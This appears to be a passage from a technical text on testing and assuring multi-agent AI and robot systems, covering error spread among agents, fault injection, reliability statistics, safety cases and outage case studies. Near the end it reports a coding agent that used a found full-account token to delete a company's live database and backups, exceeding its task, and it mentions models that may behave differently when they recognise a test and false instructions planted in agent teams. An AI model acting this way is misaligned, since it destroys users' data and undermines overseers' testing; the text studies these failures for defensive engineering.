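Adding agents had almost no effect on average (−0.3%). It helped most in financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. It did the most harm in planning, where each step depends on the one before. When the task was to craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting agent was necessary, and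 used much of its budget on messages.

The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it also puts teams at a disadvantage. A company that adds agents may well increase the total computing power too, and the study doesn't show how teams would perform in that case.

The best-known figures from Kim and colleagues are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and agents with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, and are easily misread as final error rates. On average, a single agent failed at 53.4% of tasks, independent agents at 63.0% (1.18 times the single-agent rate) and coordinated agents at 53.7% (1.01 times). The figure of 17.2 is hard to interpret because independent agents don't communicate, and the same study records no coordination failures among them. Once Kim and colleagues controlled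 for other measures, error amplification didn't significantly predict success.

They also fitted a formula to predict how well each combination would do. On results left out of the fitting, it explained 37% of the variation (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added little. The full formula was better at ranking architectures, and picked the best one in 87% of the cases left out. But those cases came from the same six sets of tasks as the fitted results, and the models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. Someone building a team of warehouse agents should compare the team with a single agent on the warehouse's own tasks.

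### When errors spread faster than agents correct them

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how one false claim spreads through a group of agents, much as epidemiologists model a disease. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ. An agent that hasn't adopted it does so with probability β for each adopter whose messages it reads. While adopters are still rare, their number tends to grow if

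βρ(A) > δ.

The matrix A records which agents read which others' messages. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly these connections feed errors back into the group. If every agent reads the messages of four others, ρ(A) is 4.

In a group of five agents with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the error grows if every agent reads all the others' messages, because βρ(A) is 0.4, which is more than δ. If each agent has a 1% chance of having adopted the claim, the chance in the next round is 0.7 × 1% + 0.4 × 1% = 1.1%. If the same agents stand in a line and exchange messages only with their neighbours, ρ(A) is about 1.73, so βρ(A) is about 0.173 and the error eventually shrinks by about 13% per round. β and δ are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the agents are connected.

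Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by giving a random codeword to one of five agents and recording which others repeated it over five rounds. For three of the patterns they tested, the results were:

| Connections | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Final share of agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub that exchanges messages with four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
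| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

Real agents almost never dropped the codeword, so the δ of 0.3 in the example is far too high. With a δ of 0.025, errors would die out in the two-way line only if β were below about 0.014. The agents had no particular reason to reject a meaningless codeword, but Xie and colleagues found that δ was just as low, between 0 and 0.02, when they fitted the model to runs with harmful false instructions.

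The criterion fails for the one-way chain. The chain's ρ(A) is 0 because no message returns to an agent that has already passed it on, so the criterion predicts that the error won't grow. But the error reached 92% of the agents, because each one passed it to the next. Engineers therefore can't use the criterion to show that a pipeline is safe.

The criterion also doesn't show how far an error will spread before the job ends. With the strictest safeguard in one framework, β fell to 0.04 and δ to 0. The inequality still held, but the error reached only 4% of the agents. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a guarantee.

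Their experiments are more useful than the formula. In six popular frameworks for building teams of agents, they added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, the error eventually reached every agent, even in some teams that included a reviewer. A coordinator can catch other agents' mistakes, but its own mistakes do the most damage. In the LangGraph framework, an error that started with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of them.

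Xie and colleagues then tested safeguards against planted errors. When agents reviewed their own messages before sending them, the final result was free of the error in only 32% of runs. A separate program that split messages into individual claims, checked them and blocked the false ones raised this to 89% to 94%, depending on how much it checked. It used 1.7 to 4.5 times as many tokens per usable result. When the program could check claims but not block them, only 3% of results were free of the error.

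### A preference that no agent had at the start

Interaction can also create a bias. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had language models play a naming game. In each round, two randomly selected agents each chose a word from a short list and were rewarded if the words matched or penalised if they didn't. The agents kept a memory of their earlier rounds. The population came to agree on one word, and it favoured particular words even when agents showed no preference in their first choice. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* notes that such a group can even agree on a word that its members are individually unlikely to choose.

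In an invented example, agents choose between A and B, and half of them start with each. Agents that agree keep their choices. When two disagree, the one that chose A switches with probability 0.6, and the one that chose B with probability 0.4. The first choices reveal no bias, because the bias lies in how agents react to disagreement. A group of two settles on B 69% of the time, a group of ten 98% of the time, and a group of 24 more than 99.9% of the time.

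If A and B were suppliers, a large group of purchasing agents would almost always buy from B, even though each agent would appear impartial in a test of its first choice. The naming game rewards agreement, so the result may not apply to agents that have no reason to agree. Ashery and colleagues did find the same effect with different prompts and sets of words.

### Benefits and failures from the same connections

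The naming game also shows a benefit, because a group that can agree without a leader doesn't depend on any one agent to do so. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. But to check one another's work, agents must read one another's messages, which is how false claims spread in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Engineers therefore can't keep the benefit and remove the risk just by adding or cutting connections.

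Interactions can do little to help or harm a system with few parts. Five agents form ten pairs, while fifty form 1,225, so interactions can help or harm a larger system in far more ways. Simple parts can still produce emergent behaviour, since robots as simple as robot A could form the jam on the loop, but that behaviour is easier to analyse. The limit of 20 robots can be found with a short calculation because their rules are simple, but there is no such calculation for 20 language models.

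Benefits and failures should also count differently in a safety argument. Engineers can rely on a benefit only if they have specified and tested it, because an update to one model might remove it. A harmful interaction counts whether or not anyone foresaw it. The gain in financial analysis is large enough to justify a team of agents, but a gain of a few per cent probably isn't, given the extra interactions to test.

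### How to test the whole system

Engineers should test the system with the same models, tools, permissions and connections it will have when deployed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices and found that agents undermine many of the assumptions behind them. An agent may choose new tools or bring in other agents while it runs, so the deployed system may no longer match the one that passed the tests. The warehouse's engineers can reduce this problem by limiting the system to a fixed list of tools and agents, and testing with all of them available. Agents also accumulate memory, so some tests should start with several weeks of realistic records instead of an empty memory.

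The tests should measure the losses and hazards that the engineers listed for the whole system, such as leaked records, late orders and robots too close to obstacles. Each agent could score well individually even if the system as a whole leaked records or jammed.

Each run has to last long enough for problems to build up. In the fully connected example, an error that starts at 1% reaches only 1.6% after five rounds and takes about 25 rounds to pass 10%, so a five-round test could easily miss the problem. Engineers also have to repeat each run, because the same agents may act differently the next time. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination for two of their six sets, so each success rate in those sets was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

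Some failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recommends fault injection, in which testers cause faults at chosen points, such as by dropping, delaying, duplicating or corrupting messages, and observe the effects. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces one form of the method, chaos engineering, to Netflix, which used programs called the Simian Army to cause failures in its live systems. Testers of a warehouse system should use a simulator or an empty hall, because a failed experiment with moving robots could injure someone.

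*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into messages between agents and into calls to the language model and other tools. It records runs with and without the fault in the same format so that engineers can compare them. They need several runs of each kind, because even two runs without a fault may differ. The tool can't yet inject faults into agents' memories, which matters if old mistakes can affect new orders.

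*SSCBench* (2026), a study of 1,191 runs with injected faults, points out that a test can show that an agent ignored evidence only if correct evidence was visible to the agent before it first used the false information. Suppose engineers tell an agent that the warehouse has 40 spare wheels when it has four, and the agent fails to order more. If the agent never opened the stock list, the test shows a failure to check, which needs a different remedy from ignoring evidence. If the stock list also showed 40, the agent had no way to find the mistake.

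Engineers should then test with different numbers of agents and robots, including more than they plan to use. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, warn that some emergent behaviour appears only at scale. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams based on Gemini 2.0 Flash improved as they grew to seven agents, then got worse as more were added. On the loop, a test with 25 robots would show engineers that the warehouse should never run more than 19.

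Varying the connections between agents helps engineers find the cause of a behaviour. If a leak disappears when they cut the link between the records agent and the mail agent, the leak depends on that link. They should also plant the same error in different agents, particularly any coordinator. When they test a safeguard, they should count finished jobs as well as blocked errors. One safeguard that Xie and colleagues tested kept the error out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of runs produced a usable result without the error.

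The number of tests grows quickly. Testing every combination of five fleet sizes, four connection patterns and ten faults 30 times takes 6,000 runs. Engineers can save time by starting with the largest fleet and the densest connections, but they can't assume that these are always the worst cases, because errors also spread along a one-way chain, which has few connections.

Engineers may be unable to assemble the whole system if some of its agents belong to other organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems whose members share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A warehouse's engineers can test its own agents together, but they can't inject faults into a supplier's agent without permission or know when the supplier will replace it. They can build stand-ins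 that send late, contradictory or malicious replies, and limit what any outside message can cause the warehouse's agents to do.

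## Estimating the remaining failure rate and arguing for release

Some risk remains after engineers have proved what they can, tested the whole warehouse and fixed every fault they found. Before the robots go into service, someone has to estimate how often they will still hit something and argue that this rate is acceptable.

### What a clean record shows

If a robot has a constant rate of λ collisions per hour, its probability of running for n hours without one is e^(−λn). At a rate of 3/n, that probability is e⁻³, or about 5%, and it is lower at higher rates. After n hours without a collision, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out, with the same confidence, only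 a risk of death above about 3%.

To show that a robot has fewer than one collision per million hours, engineers need three million hours without a collision, or 1,000 robots running day and night for 125 days. If there is one collision, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours, assuming that nobody changes the robot. If the engineers fix the fault, strictly speaking they have to start the count again, because the robot is now a different one.

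The rule also assumes that the test conditions resemble those in actual use. A thousand robots driving past the same taped pane all day provide little evidence about the failure rate in a warehouse with other panes.

### Rates too low to test

Regulators commonly require that a critical aircraft system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft.

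Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli examined two ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

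The other is to test faster than real time. That can work for a program that receives one input a day, since a computer that needs a tenth of a second per input could finish the tests in about 16 months. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion by considering an observer with no prior opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should assign probability t₀/(t₀ + t) to the system surviving another t hours. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million.

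Debugging yields less and less because frequent faults show up first and the ones that remain are rare. In tests of a command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

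Highly reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until the outage of January 1990. But it is difficult to know beforehand which systems will be this reliable.

Some later writers took these papers to mean that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) rejects that reading because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Testing the warehouse robot against its target of one collision in a million hours is expensive but not unreasonable.

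### What driverless cars have logged

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to driving. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

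By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is almost RAND's figure of 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no fatal crashes, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of those. Waymo says its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, too few to clearly distinguish even a large improvement from chance.

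Injuries are more frequent, so the evidence about them is much stronger. Waymo reports these crash rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count of three is uncertain, but even if the long-run average were nearly nine, the reduction would be about 85%.

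*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers an earlier period using a different method. The researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

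Both comparisons have limits. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their judgements were subjective, and nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, and it combines many software releases, so it doesn't give the crash rate of the current one. The human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can do better than average and still drive worse than a careful person. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

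Still, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have caused fewer injuries than human drivers on the same kinds of streets. Waymo could collect this evidence only by releasing the cars, so it can't have been the reason for releasing them. Waymo bases the release decision on a safety case and uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

### Simulating rare events

Engineers who can't wait for rare events can make them common in a simulator. Suppose low sun dazzles robot B's cameras on one trip in 10,000. With importance sampling, the engineers simulate low sun on every trip, then divide the resulting collision rate by 10,000. If 20 of 20,000 simulated trips end in a collision, low sun causes a collision on about one real trip in ten million. Simulating ordinary trips would take about 200 million runs to produce 20 of these collisions. However, the estimate depends directly on the assumed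 frequency of low sun, so if the true figure is one trip in 1,000, the risk is ten times higher.

Splitting breaks a rare event into stages. The engineers save the simulation whenever the robot's spare braking distance falls below 20 centimetres, then restart many runs from those points to see how often it falls below 10. They restart again from there to see how often the robot hits something. If one run in 100 reaches the next stage each time, a collision happens once in a million trips, and about 30,000 runs are enough for a reasonable estimate. Splitting helps less when a single event, such as failing to detect a pane of glass, can lead straight to a collision, because there are no intermediate stages to count.

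Neither method can produce a hazard that the simulator leaves out. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so the main doubts had shifted to the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run succeeded.

### Using what engineers already believe

Evidence from earlier robots, reviews and proofs can reduce the amount of testing needed, but engineers must first express it numerically. In Bayesian inference, they express it as a prior, the belief held before the test. Engineers seldom know enough to state a complete prior, and a guess made for convenience can determine the result. Littlewood and several colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. Engineers state only a partial belief, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

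Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the robot has at most one collision in ten million hours, and they want to be 95% sure that it has at most one in a million. The least favourable case is that the rate is exactly one in ten million if they are right, and just above one in a million if they are wrong, since a robot that only barely fails the target is the hardest to catch. After n clean hours, the odds that the robot meets the target are at least

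9 × e^((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) × n).

The engineers reach odds of 19 to 1, or 95%, at about 830,000 hours, little more than a quarter of the three million that the rule of three requires. If they had been only 50% sure at the start, they would need 3.3 million hours, which is more than the rule of three requires.

So the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. A robot exactly at the limit of one collision in a million hours would pass the 830,000-hour test 44% of the time. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper suggests how hard it is to justify a prior of 90%. If a team starts with no opinion of its methods and succeeds n times out of n, it should expect to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it needs eight successes in a row to be 90% sure of the ninth. Here, a success is a robot with at most one collision in ten million hours, and demonstrating one such success by testing would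 take 30 million hours without a collision.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that deliberately pessimistic limits may backfire when people use them in later decisions, and conclude that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose an old sensor has missed one obstacle in 1,000 tests and a new one has missed none in 300. The 95% upper limits on the miss rate are about 0.5% for the old sensor and 1% for the new one, so an engineer who compares only these limits will keep the old sensor, even with good reasons to expect the new one to be better.

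### Proving one part and testing the other

Suppose robot B has a planner and a separate safety monitor with its own lidar and ultrasonic sensors. The robot hits an obstacle only if the planner steers the robot into it and the monitor doesn't stop the robot. If the planner makes this mistake once in 100 hours, the monitor can fail on one such approach in 10,000 and the robot will average one collision in a million hours.

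The engineers can prove that the robot brakes in time whenever its sensors report the obstacle, so they only need to test the sensors. By the rule of three, that takes 30,000 approaches without a missed obstacle. At one approach a minute, they could finish in a test hall in 500 hours instead of three million.

The proof might rest on a mistake. For software, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recommend estimating the "probability of perfection", the probability that a program has no faults at all. If engineers are 99% sure that the monitor's software is perfect, and the planner drives at an obstacle once in 100 hours, software faults in the monitor should cause at most one collision in 10,000 hours on average. This estimate makes the worst-case assumption that a monitor with any fault never works. It doesn't need to assume that the planner and monitor fail on different obstacles, because perfect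 software handles every obstacle correctly. But being 99% sure isn't enough for a target of one collision in a million hours, and the method can't help with the sensors, which are known to be imperfect.

### An assurance case for the robot

An assurance case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. (A case about safety is usually called a safety case.) It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and continues until evidence can support each one directly. A good case also lists its defeaters, the doubts that would make a claim fail if they turned out to be true. The top claim here is that robot B hits a stationary obstacle less than once in a million hours when it operates within the limits on its card:

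| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The planner drives at an obstacle at most once in 100 hours | 80 such mistakes in 10,000 hours of trial running | The trial site was tidier than the customer's |
| The monitor's sensors miss at most one obstacle in 10,000 | 30,000 approaches in a test hall without a miss | The test obstacles differ from the ones that the planner misses |
| The robot stops in time if the sensors report the obstacle | A machine-checked proof and brake measurements | The brakes wear, or the proof is about an older program |
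| The site meets the conditions on the card | A weekly inspection | Someone mops a floor between inspections |

The weakest step is multiplying the first two rates. This requires the planner's mistakes and the sensors' misses to be independent, but an obstacle that is hard for one may be hard for both. Suppose one in ten of the obstacles the planner drives at is an untaped pane of glass at an awkward angle, and the sensors miss half of these panes. The monitor then fails to catch one in 20 of the planner's mistakes, and the robot hits something once in 2,000 hours. That is 500 times the claimed rate, even though every entry in the evidence column is still true.

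The engineers could test the sensors on obstacles that the planner has actually driven at, but they would need 30,000 of them. At one per 100 hours, collecting them would take three million hours, so the entire reduction in hours came from assuming independence.

The paper *design for validation* proposes designing the system so that its reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities nobody can measure accurately. The engineers could keep the glass taped and look for other obstacles that both parts might miss. This removes the cause they know about but doesn't prove that there are no others.

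They could also make a weaker claim. If the 10,000 trial hours included no collision, they support a rate below about one collision per 3,300 hours, without any assumption of independence. The owner might accept that rate for slow robots in an aisle closed to people. Littlewood and Strigini prefer deciding openly what risk is acceptable to overstating the evidence so that it appears to meet a stricter target.

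### What aviation authorities ask of learned components

Aviation has mostly dealt with reliability targets that testing can't confirm by regulating how developers work. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more reviews, tests and independent checks the software standard requires. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased its logic as demanding a very low failure probability, then accepting another, insufficient method because nobody could prove that probability. They later acknowledged that some people called this a caricature. Their underlying complaint is harder to dismiss, because there is little solid evidence of how much the required practices reduce failures.

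Neural networks don't fit the older standards well, because developers are expected to trace code back to requirements and can't trace a parameter value such as 0.37 to any requirement. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and keep the test data separate. They also have to justify the performance they expect on new inputs and check that the network still behaves correctly on the aircraft's own computer. The guidance covers networks whose parameters stay fixed in service. In late 2025 EASA began turning this approach into formal specifications.

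The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have drafted a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that sets out a corresponding development process. It connects requirements for the whole aircraft system with those for the data, the trained model and the final software.

These requirements address the weakest assumption in the rule of three, that test conditions resemble those in use. A network that meets them still has only a measured error rate, and careful record-keeping cannot reduce an error rate of one in 1,000 pictures to one failure in a billion hours. Designers who need the lower rate have to limit what the network can do, for example with a conventional monitor.

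### Safety cases for AI models

Developers of large language models have adopted the term "safety case", but usually for a different kind of claim. In some cases, the argument is that a model cannot cause a particular harm, such as helping a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, because skilled testers couldn't get it to. In others, it is that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried. The sketch that Mylius analysed with STPA is of the second kind. It relies on a red team, people who try to make the agent leak data past the safeguards. The argument is that the red team tried hard enough, that the safeguards will work as well in real use, and that the developers have allowed for what the tests missed.

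The robot's case is much easier to check than a general-purpose model's, because the card limits where the robot goes and what counts as a failure, whereas the model may receive almost any request. The rule of three is also much less useful against an adversary. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. But if it were close to 1%, someone who made 1,000 such attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Real attackers also look for whatever the testers overlooked instead of choosing at random. Unlike a set of brakes, a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in real use.

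Such a case can still be useful if it is narrow. Engineers can prove that an agent can't send email without a person's approval, but they can't prove that it won't mislead that person, so a developer should state the first claim with much more confidence than the second.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. The case missed the hazard that most probably caused the fire. Leveson recommends asking analysts to find out how the system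 could be unsafe instead.

Defenders of safety cases reply that checklists and test reports can hide the same bias, and that critics can at least see which step of a written argument to challenge. The Nimrod review itself recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases". Other reformers want every case to record the possible objections to its argument, called defeaters, and how each was answered.

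The reply is convincing only if someone tries hard to refute the argument. If the people who wrote the argument also list its defeaters, the list may serve only to reassure them. The robot's engineers had a strong reason to favor a 500-hour test over one of three million hours, so the owner should pay someone else to look for obstacles, such as a pane of glass, that both the planner and the monitor miss.

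## Running and changing the system after release

An assurance case describes the robots on the day their owner accepts them. After that, brakes wear, the warehouse gets new shelves, suppliers retrain their models, and engineers add protections after each fault. Large online services and robotaxi fleets have been through many such changes, and some operators publish detailed accounts of what went wrong. In several recent failures, the system stopped partly because of a mechanism meant to keep it running.

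### Three updaters and one address list

Programs reach DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), through DNS, the internet's directory of numerical addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the directory entries stay current. A planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, called a plan, and programs called enactors copy it into the directory. One enactor could do the job, but AWS runs three in separate locations in case one fails. On the night of 19 October 2025, two of them collided:

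1. The first enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. The planner wrote many newer plans, and the second enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first enactor finally wrote its old plan over the new one, relying on a check that was now out of date.
4. The second enactor cleaned up by deleting very old plans, including the one now in use.

This emptied the directory entry for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region and left the system in a state that no enactor could repair. Engineers restored the addresses by hand after two hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost twelve more hours. A program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost the registrations of many servers and tried to renew them all. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, so engineers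 had to work out that they needed to reduce the incoming work and restart the program's machines. Later, health checks failed on working equipment, and an automatic failover removed it from service until engineers switched the failover off.

Each enactor followed its program, but together they broke the rule that nobody may delete the plan in use. That rule is easy to state and to check. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a simplified model with one planner and two enactors, and the checker found the fault after storing 23,201 states. The fault is much like the one at the junction where two robots both read "free" before either drives in. In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), the first version of the model missed the fault because it treated an enactor's work as one uninterrupted step. The fault appeared only when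 the model had separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Both modellers knew where to look because they were working with hindsight, a benefit Younas acknowledges.

### A file with too many rows

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. A file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses. Cloudflare's software rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to every machine in the network.

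On 18 November 2025, as Cloudflare (2025) recounts, engineers changed the permissions on a database to make its queries safer and more reliable. The query that builds the file then began returning duplicate rows. The program that loads the file had room for 200 features, which seemed ample for the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded the limit. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, which would take 60 features only to 120, so the account leaves something out.)

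The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software had no code to handle this error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked people. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic flowed normally again after about three hours, but a backlog of logins and repeated attempts then overloaded the customer dashboard.

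The crash occurred because the file's builder exceeded the 200-feature limit, not because of a fault in the model. The limit existed to control memory use, but nobody had written it into a contract. Robot B's planner had the same weakness when it assumed a list of at most 50 obstacles. A test with 201 features would have exposed the crash. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) identifies a second missing safeguard. The company released new software in stages but sent configuration files like this one everywhere within seconds.

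### Cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests piled up and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

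The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 cars and a pool of about 70 remote assistants. One city employee spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for emergency services. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

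A warehouse could have the same problem. Suppose 100 robots each ask a person for confirmation once an hour, and each answer takes a minute. Two people can give 120 answers an hour, which is enough. If the lights then fail and every moving robot asks three times an hour, the queue grows until only 40 robots are moving, because they make all 120 requests that two people can answer in an hour. The other 60 stand waiting and block the aisles, even though each robot is behaving cautiously.

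Waymo would have needed to simulate a citywide outage with its actual number of assistants to find this in testing, because a test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal it. The simulation would also have needed to include the cars' effects on one another, since some robotaxis were blocking others, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law.

### An agent with a master key

ITPro reports that in 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds and, as far as the founder could see, the backups too. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem.

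Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes the deletion from the perspective of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found an access token stored on the user's machine and sent Railway a command to delete the data. The token gave access to the whole account, although tokens with narrower access were available. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted data at once. Railway recovered the database and has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

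Railway's interface did what its designers intended. The agent exceeded its task, but engineers should expect that from a component they can't verify. An audit of every credential the agent could read would have shown that it could reach live data.

| Failure | Protective mechanism | Did a component break its specification? | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Redundant enactors started it, failover prolonged it | Not by the published account, but nobody enforced the rule for the whole | Model checking, and a restart test at full scale |
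| Cloudflare | A memory limit triggered the crash | The file broke an unwritten assumption | A test with an oversized file, or staged release |
| Waymo | Requests for confirmation caused the queue | None reported | Simulating a city-wide outage |
| Railway | The undo period was missing from one route | The agent exceeded its task | An audit of credentials |

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Perrow called these normal accidents, and a system is prone to them when its parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee or quickly understand and it is also so tightly coupled that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Operators need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but a tightly coupled system also needs strict central procedures,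 and Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide both. Redundancy may not help, because backups add interactions of their own.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley responded to Perrow with examples of organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. These organisations train constantly, treat small errors as warnings, and let authority pass to whoever knows most when something goes wrong. They follow central procedures in quiet periods and improvise in a crisis, a combination Perrow thought impossible.

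Leveson and several colleagues criticised both schools in 2009. They argued that Perrow was too pessimistic because he paid little attention to designing out the dangerous interactions, and that the Berkeley researchers treated reliability and safety as the same thing. An enactor can do its job reliably and still delete the wrong plan, and a car that stops whenever it is unsure may be unreliable but safe. Leveson's alternative is to state constraints for the whole system and design controls that enforce them, as STPA does.

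Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They criticize developers for treating a model's safety test scores as evidence that the deployed system is safe. They also reject the idea that disasters are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions, because people often knew about the danger beforehand and had reasons not to act. For example, some engineers knew that the seals on the space shuttle Challenger were a risk before it exploded in 1986.

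The AWS outage fits Perrow's description best, because the enactors interacted in an unexpected way and the empty entry cut off customers immediately. But a fairly small model exposes the fault, which supports Leveson's view that engineers can design such interactions out. Coupling is also partly a choice. Cloudflare had built its system to send the configuration to the whole network within seconds, and the company later slowed down most of its own changes.

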